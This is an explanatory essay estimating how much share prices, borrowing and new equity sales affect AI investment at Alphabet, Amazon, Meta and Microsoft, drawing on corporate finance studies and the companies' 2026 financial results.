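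A company's share price affects its investment less when it can borrow. In one model, if the shares are underpriced by 10%, a project effectively costs 10% more when the company must fund all of it by issuing shares, but only 3% more when lenders will cover 70%. This is relevant to data centers, which companies can partly fund with debt.

The model also implies that a company with overpriced shares should sell as many as it can, but has no reason to spend the money on a bad data center, because it could buy bonds instead. Raising the price of shares that managers already consider expensive might then have no effect on investment. In practice, managers don't know exactly what their shares are worth, and some may treat a high price as a real fall in the cost of capital.

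To test the model, Baker and colleagues ranked companies by an index that Kaplan and Zingales had developed from a close study of 49 manufacturers:

$$-1.002\,\frac{\text{cash flow}}{\text{assets}} - 39.368\,\frac{\text{dividends}}{\text{assets}} - 1.315\,\frac{\text{cash}}{\text{assets}} + 3.139 \times \text{leverage}.$$

Leverage is debt as a fraction of debt plus shareholders' equity. A company with a high score has a lot of debt, little cash and small dividends. The four parts of the score have very unequal weights, so paying out an extra 1% of assets in dividends lowers the score as much as holding extra cash worth 30% of assets. But weighting the four parts equally gave similar results.

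They then divided the companies into five groups by score and estimated how much each group's investment rose with q, using 52,101 yearly observations from 1980 to 1999. The response was 0.012 in the least dependent group and 0.033 in the most dependent. Since they divided both investment and market value by the same figure for assets, these responses mean that an extra dollar of market value went with 1.2 cents of extra capital expenditure in the next year at the least dependent companies, and 3.3 cents at the most dependent.

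Neither number isolates the effect of the share price, because q also rises when a company's prospects improve. Errors in measuring q, on the other hand, make the response look smaller than it is. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, but it could still mislead if, for example, indebted companies have different kinds of projects.

Baker and his co-authors therefore tried a second measure of mispricing. Overpriced shares should have poor returns later, so they checked whether companies invested more just before three years of poor returns. The companies did, and the relationship was almost twice as strong in the most dependent group as in the least dependent one. It was above zero even in the least dependent group, which suggests that companies with plenty of money also give some weight to the cost of capital.

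### Price falls without bad news

The 2008 financial crisis provided something closer to an experiment. Some mutual funds had lost heavily on bank shares, and their clients withdrew money. To pay them, the funds had to sell shares in other companies, many of them unrelated to banking. *Real Effects of Stock Underpricing* (Hau and Lai, 2013) compared the US companies that these funds owned most heavily with others in the same industries.

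The forced sales left the affected shares underpriced by an average of 37%. At the worst point, in late 2008 and early 2009, the companies invested about 20% less than their industry peers. Their employment growth in 2009 was 4.7 percentage points lower.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation with q, because a fund's losses on banks have little to do with the prospects of a toolmaker it also owns. The funds with large bank holdings might have favored the same kinds of other companies, and those companies might have been about to do badly anyway. Hau and Lai found little sign of this. Any two of the troubled funds had only about 7% of their non-financial holdings in common, and the affected companies had no unusual returns before the crisis.

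Hau and Lai then divided companies by size and age, since small, young companies usually find it hardest to raise money. In the third likely to find it hardest, companies with underpriced shares invested 26% less than the others over a year. In the third likely to find it easiest, they found no significant difference, even when the shares were severely underpriced.

The large AI companies would clearly belong to the least constrained third by these measures. They are among the biggest companies in the world, and even the most recently listed, Meta, went public in 2012. But size and age don't measure whether a company's spending plans have outgrown its cash, as arguably happened at some of them in 2026. If Alphabet responded like a constrained company in this study, cutting investment by 26% when its shares were 37% too cheap, its pass-through would be a little over 3 cents.

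The estimated effect of zero for large companies might also be too low for a lasting change in ownership, because the forced sales were temporary. Prices began to recover in the spring of 2009, and a company with enough cash could wait for that, but it couldn't wait out a permanent rise in its cost of capital.

Other studies of mispricing disagree with each other. Among those that Hau and Lai discuss, Bakke and Whited found no evidence that investment responds to mispricing. Gao and Lou studied companies whose shares mutual funds had made too expensive by buying them with new money from clients, which is closer to what an enthusiastic saver does. They found that these companies invested more, particularly if they were financially constrained.

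### Hurdle rates

Most large companies approve a project only if they expect it to earn at least a certain yearly return, called a hurdle rate. In textbooks, the hurdle rate equals the cost of capital, so any change in the cost of capital immediately changes which projects a company approves.

For example, suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will bring in $1.494 billion a year, after running costs, for ten years. If the company's cost of capital is 8%, that income is worth about $10.025 billion today, so the company builds the data center and gains $25 million. Now suppose a divestment movement raises the cost of capital by 0.1 percentage points. (With the price impact of 0.5 from the previous section, investors would have to sell about $200 billion of Alphabet shares and not buy them back.) At 8.1%, the same income is worth $9.98 billion, and the company would lose $20 million by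 building.

The textbook company cancels the project, but only because the project was so close to break-even. The 0.1-point rise lowered the data center's value by $45 million, or 0.45% of its cost. Nobody can forecast ten years of demand for AI to within 0.45%, so a change this small would affect few real decisions.

Real companies also keep their hurdle rates well above their cost of capital. *Sticky Discount Rates* (Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, 2025) gives the example of the software company Intuit, which in 2014 required 15% from its projects while putting its cost of capital at 9% or 9.5%. The average gap is about 3 percentage points. A company with an 8% cost of capital and an 11% hurdle rate would require about $1.7 billion a year from the $10 billion data center. At either cost of capital, it would reject the data center described above and approve one that earned 12%, so these decisions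 would change only if the company changed its hurdle rate.

Companies rarely invest more when their share price rises. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2023) collected hurdle rates, the minimum returns companies require from new investments, from quarterly calls with investors at about 2,500 companies in 20 countries. When a company's estimate of its own cost of capital rose by 1 percentage point, its hurdle rate did not change, on average, within two years. It had risen by 0.25 points after three or four years, and by about 0.7 points after seven to eleven years. A later summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), describes the long-run adjustment as close to one-to-one, which somewhat overstates the 0.7-point rise.

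Most companies update their estimate of the cost of capital every year, so ignorance doesn't explain why they keep their hurdle rates stable. Many managers argue that a stable hurdle rate shows investors that they are careful with money and stops them from expanding for the sake of it. Gormsen and Huber find that companies with more market power have been better able to keep their hurdle rates stable while the cost of capital fell, because competitors don't force them to accept lower returns. This probably describes Alphabet's search business well, though less so its AI business, where it has strong rivals.

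The slow adjustment can also explain why q has been a poor guide to recent investment. Share prices rose a great deal after 2002, which according to the theory should have led to a huge investment boom. Instead, US companies invested less than the theory predicted, and by 2019 the shortfall was equal to about 20% of their capital. The widening gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital explains most of the shortfall.

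Hurdle rates do affect spending when they move. In the same data, a 1-point wider gap between a company's hurdle rate and its cost of capital went with a fall of 0.9 points in the next year's investment rate, which is investment as a percentage of the company's capital. A rough pass-through for Alphabet follows from this. In the previous section, an extra $5 billion of market value lowered its cost of capital by 0.005 points. After seven to eleven years, the hurdle rate would fall by 0.7 times as much, and if Alphabet has $400 billion of capital (an assumption), the extra investment is

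$$0.005\% \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times \$400\text{ billion} \approx \$13\text{ million a year}.$$

That is about 0.25 cents for each extra dollar of market value. The figure is zero within two years and 0.09 cents after three or four years.

These are averages. A tiny fall in the cost of capital makes a company slightly more likely to cut its hurdle rate from 11% to 10.5% or 10%, or makes it do so slightly sooner, but no company would change its rate to 10.9965%. Some companies also adjust much faster than average. *Hurdle Rates*, an article in the newsletter Capital Gains, quotes the warehouse company Prologis as saying that it reviews its cost of capital every four to six weeks and uses it to guide most of its investments.

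A company may also not notice when shareholders' moral views change the return they require. Many companies estimate that return with a standard formula, the capital asset pricing model. It uses interest rates, the average return on the stock market and how strongly the company's shares move with the market, but not the company's share price. If savers push up Alphabet's price without changing how it moves from day to day, the estimate stays the same.

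Still, some evidence suggests that companies notice when the movement is large enough. Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2023) found in *Climate Capitalists* that between 2016 and 2023, when money was pouring into sustainable funds, environmentally friendly companies put their cost of capital 1 percentage point lower than polluting companies did. Some energy companies also used a lower rate for their cleaner divisions. Ethical investors probably caused only part of the difference, because governments were also becoming more concerned about the climate, which made polluting businesses riskier. The difference is also far larger than the formula in the previous section would predict from divestment alone.

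### Research spending

Most of these results are about buildings and equipment, while much of the money spent on research goes to salaries. A bank can seize a data center if a company fails to repay a loan, but it can't seize what researchers know, so companies that lack cash tend to fund research by selling shares. Research spending might therefore respond more strongly to share prices than construction spending does.

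The evidence partly supports the idea that companies spend more on research when their share price rises. When Baker and colleagues added research and development to capital expenditure, the average response to an extra dollar of market value was 2.8 cents, compared with 2.1 cents for capital expenditure alone, which implies about 0.7 cents of extra research spending. The response was again larger at equity-dependent companies.

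Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied the boom in research spending at US high-tech companies in the 1990s. Young companies spent more on research when they had more cash coming in or had sold more shares. These effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom. Mature companies showed no significant effect from either source. The study measures how much money companies raised, not their share prices, but a rising stock market was a large part of why young companies could raise so much.

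The boom shows that cheap equity can speed up a whole field of technology, as worried savers fear. But most of the effect came from young companies, not ones like Alphabet or Microsoft. Their closest equivalents in AI are the developers that rely on investors for most of their funding, and a saver who avoids shares in the large AI companies has no direct effect on those developers.

Dong, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2021) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Misvaluation and Corporate Inventiveness*. They compared share prices with estimates of the shares' value based on analysts' profit forecasts. Overvalued companies spent more on research, and their patents were more original. Most of the effect on research did not come from selling new shares. If that is right, a company with plenty of cash may also do more research when its shares are expensive, perhaps because its managers feel free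 to attempt ambitious projects that excite investors. But the shares may not really have been overvalued, since analysts may underestimate the companies whose research is most promising.

Equipment and research are also harder to separate in AI than in these studies. Capital expenditure includes the chips used for AI experiments, so the effect of a higher share price on capital expenditure already includes part of its effect on AI research.

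### Costlier capital can worsen a company's conduct

Avoiding a company's shares could also backfire. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that heavy polluters polluted more when their cost of capital rose, while companies that were already clean changed their environmental impact very little when their cost of capital fell. The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing website, reports that in this study a 1-point rise in a polluting company's cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions for each $1 million of sales.

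A likely reason is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, so a company that must pay more to raise money will keep running its old plant. The result is for emissions per dollar of sales, so the company could still have grown more slowly and emitted less in total.

The analogy mostly fails for the speed of AI research, because faster research requires a lot of new investment, whereas an old power plant pollutes without any. AI research is the kind of expensive, long-term project that companies are less likely to fund when capital costs more.

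The analogy with polluters works better for how carefully a company develops AI than for how fast. Safety testing costs money and can delay a release, so a company under financial pressure might cut it before cutting research on new models. A saver who worries more about careless development than about speed should take this possibility seriously, but there is no comparable study of AI companies. Most divestment would also have a tiny effect. Even among polluters, the 0.005-point change from selling $10 billion of shares would correspond to only about 0.03 tonnes per $1 million of revenue.

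### A range for the pass-through

The table shows the yearly pass-through that each approach implies. The figures from Hau and Lai, Gormsen and Huber, and Morck and his co-authors are the conversions for Alphabet given above.

| Evidence | Company doesn't need outside money | Company needs outside money |
|---|---|---|
| Morck and colleagues, all companies | 1.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Baker and colleagues, least and most dependent | 1.2 cents | 3.3 cents |
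| Hau and Lai, least and most constrained | about 0 | about 3 cents |
| Gormsen and Huber, after 7 to 11 years | 0.25 cents | no separate estimate |

For a large company that can pay for its plans with its own cash, a pass-through between 0 and 1 cent a year seems reasonable, with 0.2 cents as a single guess. The two highest figures in that column almost certainly include the effect of good prospects. The approaches that better exclude this effect, or that follow the company's actual decision rule, give much lower numbers.

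For a company that needs outside money, a reasonable range is 1 to 4 cents, with 2 cents as the best single guess. That guess is below the 3 cents estimated for the most constrained companies because those were mostly small, young or heavily indebted. A very large company that is short of cash can usually borrow on good terms, and the more it borrows, the less its share price matters. If it sells shares instead, its pass-through could be near the top of the range.

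With these guesses, an extra $1,000 of market value leads to about $2 a year of extra investment at a company with enough cash and about $20 a year at a company without it.

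## Are the large AI companies short of cash?

Many people used to think that the large AI companies had more cash than they could use. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its risks, advised readers not to invest in an AI company that "could plausibly be funding constrained". He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which he thought had so much cash that their share prices hardly affected their funding. He did not make one for Facebook. The same year, a participant in a discussion on the online forum LessWrong said that Microsoft and Google had "infinite war chests", so their spending on AI wouldn't depend on who bought their shares.

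Alphabet bought back $61.5 billion of its shares in 2023, according to edgar.tools, a site that collects company filings. It still had about $111 billion of cash and securities at the end of that year. Its managers could have spent another $50 billion on data centers by buying back fewer shares, without needing a lender or a higher share price.

While a company is returning tens of billions of dollars a year to its shareholders, buybacks act as a buffer between its funding and its investment. An extra dollar of funding will probably go back to shareholders too, and a missing dollar will come out of the buybacks, so the company's investment stays the same in both cases.

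The layoffs at technology companies, which led some people to doubt the argument at the time, were weak evidence of a cash shortage, because a company that can spend $61.5 billion on its own shares can afford to keep its staff. A better objection is that a company with plenty of cash may still invest slightly more when its cost of capital falls. In the previous section, the estimate for such a company was 0.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of market value, which is small enough that "infinite war chests" was a reasonable simplification.

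The surplus lasted into 2025. In the third quarter of that year, Microsoft had $25.7 billion of free cash flow, according to VectorShift's *2026 q1 summary*. Meta reported free cash flow of $10.6 billion and holdings of $44.5 billion in cash and securities.

### The end of the surplus

Alphabet's buybacks shrank from $15.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $5.5 billion in the last quarter, and to nothing in early 2026, according to the data site opencapital.sh. Its quarterly capital expenditure rose by $27.4 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so canceling a $15.1 billion buyback would pay for only a little over half of the increase.

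The table shows the financial position of all four companies in late 2026. The cash flows cover July to September, except Amazon's, which it reports over twelve months.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Debt sold in 2026 | Buybacks | Spending plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | about $80bn | none | $195–205bn in 2026, more in 2027 |
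| Amazon (12 months) | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn | about $99bn | rarely any | about $220bn in 2026, significantly more in 2027 |
| Meta | about $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | at least $25bn | none in late 2025 | $135–145bn in 2026 |
| Microsoft | more than its cash spending on equipment | $45.2bn | positive | none | part of $10.2bn returned to shareholders | about $170bn in 2026 |

The debt figures come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of this debt, so he has a reason to want the borrowers to look healthy.

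Alphabet's negative free cash flow in the third quarter makes its cash problem look worse than it is. Rijo calculates that $17.4 billion went to changes in working capital, which is money tied up in things like inventory, unpaid customer bills and tax payments. Without those changes, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Part of the money went into inventory, which grew more than fivefold in 2026. Some of that growth may be because Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips. Over the previous twelve months, free cash flow was still positive, at $19.7 billion.

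To meet its plan for 2026, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion on capital expenditure in the last three months of the year, more than its operations brought in during the third quarter even excluding working capital changes. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet's management expects capital expenditure to increase further in 2027. 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, puts it at more than $300 billion, which may be an analysts' forecast. Alphabet's operations generated about $180 billion in the past twelve months. If that grows by 15% and capital expenditure reaches $300 billion, Alphabet will need more than $90 billion from its reserves or outside financing.

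Amazon has the largest gap. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year, although its operating cash flow rose by 29%. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company raised its 2026 capital spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion spent in 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon can fund the plan and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the call.

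Meta's gap is much smaller, at $2.1 billion for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). But Meta had little to spare before its spending jumped. In 2025, its operating cash flow was $115.8 billion, and it spent $72.2 billion on capital expenditure and $31.6 billion on buybacks and dividends. Meta plans to raise capital expenditure by $63 billion to $73 billion in 2026, so stopping buybacks and dividends would pay for half of the increase at most.

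Microsoft is the exception. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year that ends in June 2027 (Herrera, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, 2026). Free cash flow was $19.6 billion from April to June 2026 (The Star, *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex*, 2026). Microsoft sold no bonds in 2026. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders from July to September (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*).

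Even so, Microsoft relies on other people's money more than its free cash flow suggests. It has signed $329.1 billion of data center leases that haven't started yet. Someone else pays for those buildings up front, often with borrowed money, and Microsoft pays rent over many years. Brill notes that other AI companies raise a lot of money in similar ways, through separate entities whose debt doesn't appear on the AI companies' balance sheets.

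So Alphabet, Amazon and Meta no longer have "infinite war chests". Brill expects the large cloud companies' combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029. This forecast is uncertain because the industry's spending plans have changed every few months, but even if the shortfall is only half as large as he expects, these companies will need a lot of outside money for at least another year.

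### Needing outside money and being constrained

A company can need outside money without being financially constrained. Suppose a company has $40 billion of its own cash and is considering five data centers that cost $10 billion each. It expects the least promising one to return 10% a year. If outside money costs 8%, the company raises $10 billion and builds all five. If outside money costs 12%, it builds only four. It needs outside money for the fifth data center in both cases, but it is constrained only in the second.

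One test of whether a company is short of cash is what it would do with an unexpected gift of $10 billion. A company that was already building everything worth building would just raise less from outside, while a company short of cash would build a data center it otherwise couldn't fund. A higher share price is also most likely to increase investment at a company that is short of cash.

Nobody can run this experiment on Amazon, but a company short of cash might show other signs. It might fail to sell its bonds, pay much more for outside money than it costs to use its own cash, or cancel projects it still considers profitable.

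There is little sign of failed bond sales. In November 2026, Meta sold €9 billion of bonds in its first sale in euros. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) reports that investors placed a record €53 billion of orders, almost six times what Meta was selling. Investors often ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, so Meta probably couldn't have raised €53 billion at the same price. But it could almost certainly have raised more than €9 billion.

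The companies have also raised more than they immediately needed. Alphabet's free cash flow was about −$5 billion over the first nine months of 2026, but it sold about $80 billion of bonds during the year, as well as new shares. Amazon's bond sales were more than twice its shortfall over the past twelve months. This shows that the companies could get the money, but it doesn't prove that their managers feel secure, because companies sometimes borrow early when they fear that lenders will be less generous later.

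As for canceled projects, three of the four companies raised their spending plans for 2026 during the year. Alphabet went from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion in July. Meta raised the bottom of its range to $135 billion, as EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports. Only Microsoft, which has the most cash to spare, lowered its plans. Its forecast for the calendar year fell from $190 billion in July to about $170 billion by October. Hood said that deliveries of outside computing capacity had been late and that demand still exceeded supply. If a lack of money were the main limit on spending, we would expect Microsoft to be the last of the four to cut back.

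This evidence is limited because companies rarely announce the projects they would have approved if money had been cheaper. Amazon, for example, might have planned to spend $250 billion if it had had another $100 billion of its own cash. A rising spending plan therefore rules out a severe cash constraint, but the company could still face a mild one.

### What lenders charge

The price of borrowing is a more precise test. A company pays a higher interest rate than a government does to borrow for the same length of time in the same currency, because the company is more likely to default. The difference between the two rates is the credit spread. If the US government pays 5% on ten-year bonds and a company pays 5.8%, the company's spread is 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points.

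Part of the spread covers the losses that lenders expect:

$$\text{spread needed to cover losses} \approx \text{yearly chance of default} \times \text{fraction lost in a default}.$$

If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, a spread of 0.8 points would cover a yearly default chance of about 1.3%. Companies with good credit ratings default much less often than that. The rest of the spread pays lenders for other things, such as the risk that many borrowers get into trouble at once or that the bond is hard to sell in a crisis.

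Spreads were still low in November 2026. Brill puts the average for US companies with good ratings at a little under 0.8 points and says that heavy borrowing by technology companies hasn't affected the broader market so far. That average could hide wider spreads at the companies borrowing most. Brill cites Oracle, a software company that is also building AI data centers, as an example of a company that lenders have become nervous about. Its spreads widened when its financing needs began to raise doubts.

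The interest rates on Meta's bonds look more worrying at first. Its euro bonds pay between 4.3% a year for those due in 2031 and 6.4% for those due in 2065, with an average of about 5.3%. A week earlier, it had sold $15 billion of dollar notes that pay up to 7.5%. Meta issued its first bond in August 2022 and now owes bondholders about $109 billion.

But coupons include the interest rate that governments pay, and interest rates in general are high. Brill reports that the total yield on highly rated corporate bonds is near the 80th percentile of the past decade, even though spreads are low. If the US government paid 5.5% (an invented figure) to borrow for 30 years, Meta's 7.5% notes would have a spread of 2 percentage points. That would be well above the average for a highly rated company, although part of the difference would come from the notes' unusually long term.

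The 2-point spread suggests that Meta is mildly constrained at most. Borrowing costs Meta more than using its own cash, which it could otherwise keep in government bonds. But some of the spread is fair payment for the risk of default, and the bond rate is still below the return that many companies require from a new project. If Meta requires an 11% return, a data center that it would fund with its own cash is probably still worth funding with a bond at 7.5%. The comparison is imperfect because more debt also makes the shares riskier, so shareholders want a higher return.

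Brill also sees lenders becoming more careful. They increasingly prefer finished data centers to ones under construction, and they want faster repayment and stronger guarantees in case a tenant leaves. Invesco is holding back some money because it expects borrowers to offer better terms later. If other large lenders do the same, spreads will rise. But the companies' yearly earnings have grown almost as much as their debts. By Brill's count, large cloud companies' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization have risen by $323 billion. Borrowers with that kind of earnings growth are usually safe, provided the earnings last.

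The Bank of England has warned that debt-funded investment in AI could add to risks in the financial system. Central banks worry about borrowing booms when lenders are supplying money too easily, so the warning is weak evidence that AI companies are short of cash now. It is better evidence that they could suddenly become short of cash, since lenders who have all lent heavily to one industry may pull back at the same time.

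### Does borrowing make the share price matter?

In a 2026 LessWrong post, ashl argued that the recent bond sales should change people's minds about owning shares in these companies. ashl reasoned that if even Google has to raise money, the companies can't build as many data centers as they want without borrowing. Buying their shares raises the share price, which lets them borrow more to pay for more data centers.

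Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can no longer pay for everything themselves, so the first half of this argument is right about them. But the second half depends on the share price affecting borrowing, and bond sales alone don't show how strong that effect is. If lenders will supply all the money a company wants at nearly the same interest rate, its investment depends on that rate, and a slightly higher share price changes little.

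The value of a company's shares is linked to how safe it is to lend to, because lenders must be paid before shareholders. Shareholders therefore take the first losses if the business shrinks, and the total value of the shares roughly measures how much value the business can lose before its lenders lose money. A company with valuable shares can also sell shares to repay its debts.

But Alphabet already has a great deal of this protection. *Alphabet Inc*, an analysis from August 2026, puts the company's debt at about $126 billion and the value of its shares at about $4.3 trillion. Alphabet could repay all this debt by selling new shares worth about 3% of the company. Its business would have to lose about 97% of its value before it was worth less than its debts.

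A standard model from the economist Robert Merton treats a company as in danger of default when the value of its business falls below what it owes. The distance from this point, measured in standard deviations of the possible changes in value, is roughly

$$\frac{\ln(V/D)}{\sigma\sqrt{T}},$$

where $V$ is the value of the business, $D$ is the debt, $\sigma$ is the yearly volatility of the business's value and $T$ is the number of years. (This version ignores the growth that investors expect.) With a volatility of 35%, which is an assumption, and a period of ten years, Alphabet is about 3.2 standard deviations from default. Now suppose a movement sells $10 billion of Alphabet shares for good and lowers its market value by $5 billion, as in the earlier estimate of price impact. The distance shrinks by about 0.001 standard deviations. No lender would notice.

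Lenders may react to share prices more than this model implies. For a cruder estimate, suppose a 30% fall in Alphabet's share price would widen its credit spread by half a percentage point. If the effect is proportional, the $5 billion loss of market value, about 0.12%, would widen the spread by 0.002 percentage points, adding $1.6 million to Alphabet's yearly interest on $80 billion of new debt. If Alphabet also raised its hurdle rate by the full 0.002 points, it would invest about $7 million less a year, based on the response of investment in the previous section. That is 0.14 cents for each dollar of lost market value, much less than the 2 cents suggested earlier for a company that needs outside money.

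Lenders' own account of what they look at also suggests that share prices matter little to them. Brill, writing as a bond investor, discusses the companies' earnings, cash flow, debt and lease contracts at length, but share prices play almost no part in the analysis. Share prices and bond spreads often move together, but mostly because both respond to news about profits, and a saver who sells for moral reasons doesn't bring any such news.

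Borrowing therefore makes the share price matter somewhat more than it did in 2023, but its main effect is to make lenders more important. A person worried about bond-funded data centers has a stronger reason to avoid the companies' new bonds than their existing shares, because the company receives the money paid for a new bond. Many savers lend to these companies without knowing it, because bond index funds usually buy new bonds from large borrowers.

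The link could become much stronger if lenders start to want more protection before they lend the companies more. A company in that position has to sell shares, as Alphabet and Meta have already begun to do, or invest less. Share sales are better evidence than bond sales for ashl's conclusion.

Recent falls in share prices don't yet show how much share prices affect investment. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% after its October results, a loss of over $430 billion for a company worth $4.3 trillion. If Alphabet invests 2 cents less a year for each dollar of market value it loses, its investment would fall by almost $9 billion a year. At 0.2 cents, it would fall by less than $1 billion. But Alphabet's spending plan for 2026 has a range of $10 billion, so even the larger cut could fit within it. The fall in the share price also followed disappointing profits and cash flow, which could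 change Alphabet's plans by themselves.

### The four companies

Microsoft isn't financially constrained, and it barely needs outside money except through leases. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese article on Microsoft's results, reports that about 75% of its capital expenditure went to short-lived equipment such as processors, up from half a year earlier. This equipment starts earning money soon after delivery, so Microsoft can pay for much of it from the income it produces. The old argument about war chests therefore still applies reasonably well to Microsoft, and 0.2 cents a year for each dollar of market value remains a fair guess for its pass-through. The main reason for caution is the $329.1 billion of future leases, which will leave Microsoft with less cash to spare once the payments start.

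Amazon needs outside money more than any of the others, but it has been able to borrow far more than its shortfall while raising its spending plans. A higher share price does little for a company that can fund its data centers with bonds. The estimates of 1 to 4 cents in the previous section came mostly from companies that couldn't borrow this easily, so about 0.5 cents seems more reasonable for Amazon. If its spending rises significantly in 2027, as management expects, and its cloud business grows by less than the 40% a year that Jassy predicts, it might no longer be able to borrow as much as it needs on good terms, and the estimate should then be higher.

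Alphabet had positive free cash flow over the past twelve months, and its debt is tiny compared with its market value. By those measures it is less constrained than Amazon. But it has chosen to sell shares as well as bonds, which exposes it more directly to its share price, so 1 cent is a better guess than 0.5. Alphabet also has $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). It must honor the contracts it has signed even if its share price falls, so a lower price would mainly affect contracts it has yet to sign.

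Meta is the closest to being constrained. Its quarterly shortfall is small, but in November it agreed to pay as much as 7.5% a year on some of its debt, and it has sold new shares within four years of issuing its first bond. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so lenders have less to fall back on if advertising weakens or if AI doesn't improve it as much as Meta hopes. The €53 billion of orders for its bonds is still strong evidence that it can raise money when it wants to. The earlier guess of 2 cents is about right for Meta, and is ten times the figure for Microsoft.

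## Is buying newly issued shares different?

When Alphabet sells a new share, the buyer's money goes to Alphabet, not another investor. For someone who doesn't want to pay for AI, this may be a reason to worry more about new shares than old ones, though a buyer's effect can be much smaller than the sum they paid. A company that sells shares usually decides how much money it wants and then looks for buyers, so if one buyer stays away, it may get the same money from another.

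### Alphabet's sale of June 2026

On June 1, 2026, Alphabet announced that it would sell $80 billion of shares. The next day, it set the prices and increased the total to $84.75 billion (Alphabet, 2026). The Brazilian oil company Petrobras had set the previous record for a share sale in 2010, according to *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). Alphabet's total then grew to $90 billion because the banks running the sale used their options to buy more shares, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), by Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb.

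About $20.7 billion came from an underwritten offering of ordinary shares, in which banks buy the new shares from the company and resell them to investors at a slightly higher price. The company knows how much it will get, and the banks bear the risk that some shares don't sell. Investors paid $355.20 for a Class A share, which carries a vote, and $351.80 for a Class C share, which doesn't. About 1% of the money went to fees. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought another $10 billion of ordinary shares directly from Alphabet.

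A further $19.3 billion came from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend for a few years and then turns into ordinary shares. Each of Alphabet's preferred shares cost $1,000 (investors could buy a twentieth of one for $50) and pays $62.50 a year. In May 2029, it turns into a number of ordinary shares that depends on their price at the time. For the series that converts into Class A shares:

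- If the price is about $355 or less, the holder gets 2.816 shares. At $300, these are worth about $845.
- If the price is between $355 and $444, the holder gets $1,000 worth of shares. At $400, that is 2.5 shares.
- If the price is above $444, the holder gets 2.252 shares. At $500, these are worth $1,126.

The holder bears the full loss if the price falls but gets none of the first 25% of any rise, and the dividend compensates for this. Alphabet gets the cash now and issues the ordinary shares later, on terms based on its June 2026 share price. It spent part of the cash on contracts with banks that will offset some of the dilution if its share price rises.

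The remaining $40 billion is an at-the-market program, in which Alphabet sells new shares gradually through ordinary trading. Alphabet planned to start these sales in the third quarter, so the $12.4 billion of new shares that Rijo reports for that quarter probably all came through the program.

Alphabet had therefore raised about $62 billion, before fees, by the end of September, equal to almost two thirds of its capital expenditure from April to September. But it didn't need most of this money right away, so much of what investors paid in June may fund data centers in 2027.

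Alphabet's stated uses for the money are also fairly broad. It intends to use the proceeds from the underwritten offerings and from Berkshire for "general corporate purposes", which include AI data centers and computing power. The money from the at-the-market program is mainly for taxes due when employees receive shares as part of their pay. But if Alphabet would otherwise have paid these taxes from its own cash, selling the new shares frees the same amount for AI.

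### Meta's sale of October 2026

Meta had not issued new stock to raise money since 2013, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). On October 26, 2026, Meta priced two offerings totaling $37.5 billion (Meta, 2026). One was $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which works much like Alphabet's.

The other was a forward sale of 40 million Class A shares at $625 each, or $25 billion. In a forward sale, investors buy shares now but the company gets its money later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) describes the arrangement, which works roughly as follows:

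1. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs borrow existing Meta shares from other investors.
2. They sell the borrowed shares to the public through underwriters. Meta receives nothing at this point.
3. On dates that Meta chooses, but no later than November 19, 2027, Meta issues new shares to the two banks and receives about $24.9 billion.
4. The banks use the new shares to repay the investors who lent them the old ones.

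A forward sale suits a company that expects to need money but doesn't need it yet. Meta had $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and the forward sale let it fix a price before spending that money. Because the price is fixed, a saver who sells Meta shares in 2027 will have almost no effect on what Meta gets for these 40 million shares, though one who sold before the pricing could have had some effect.

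Meta may also start an at-the-market program of up to $60 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) reports that Meta doesn't expect the program to begin before 2027, hasn't agreed on the terms and may never raise the full amount. Adding the $60 billion to the amount already raised would therefore overstate Meta's funding.

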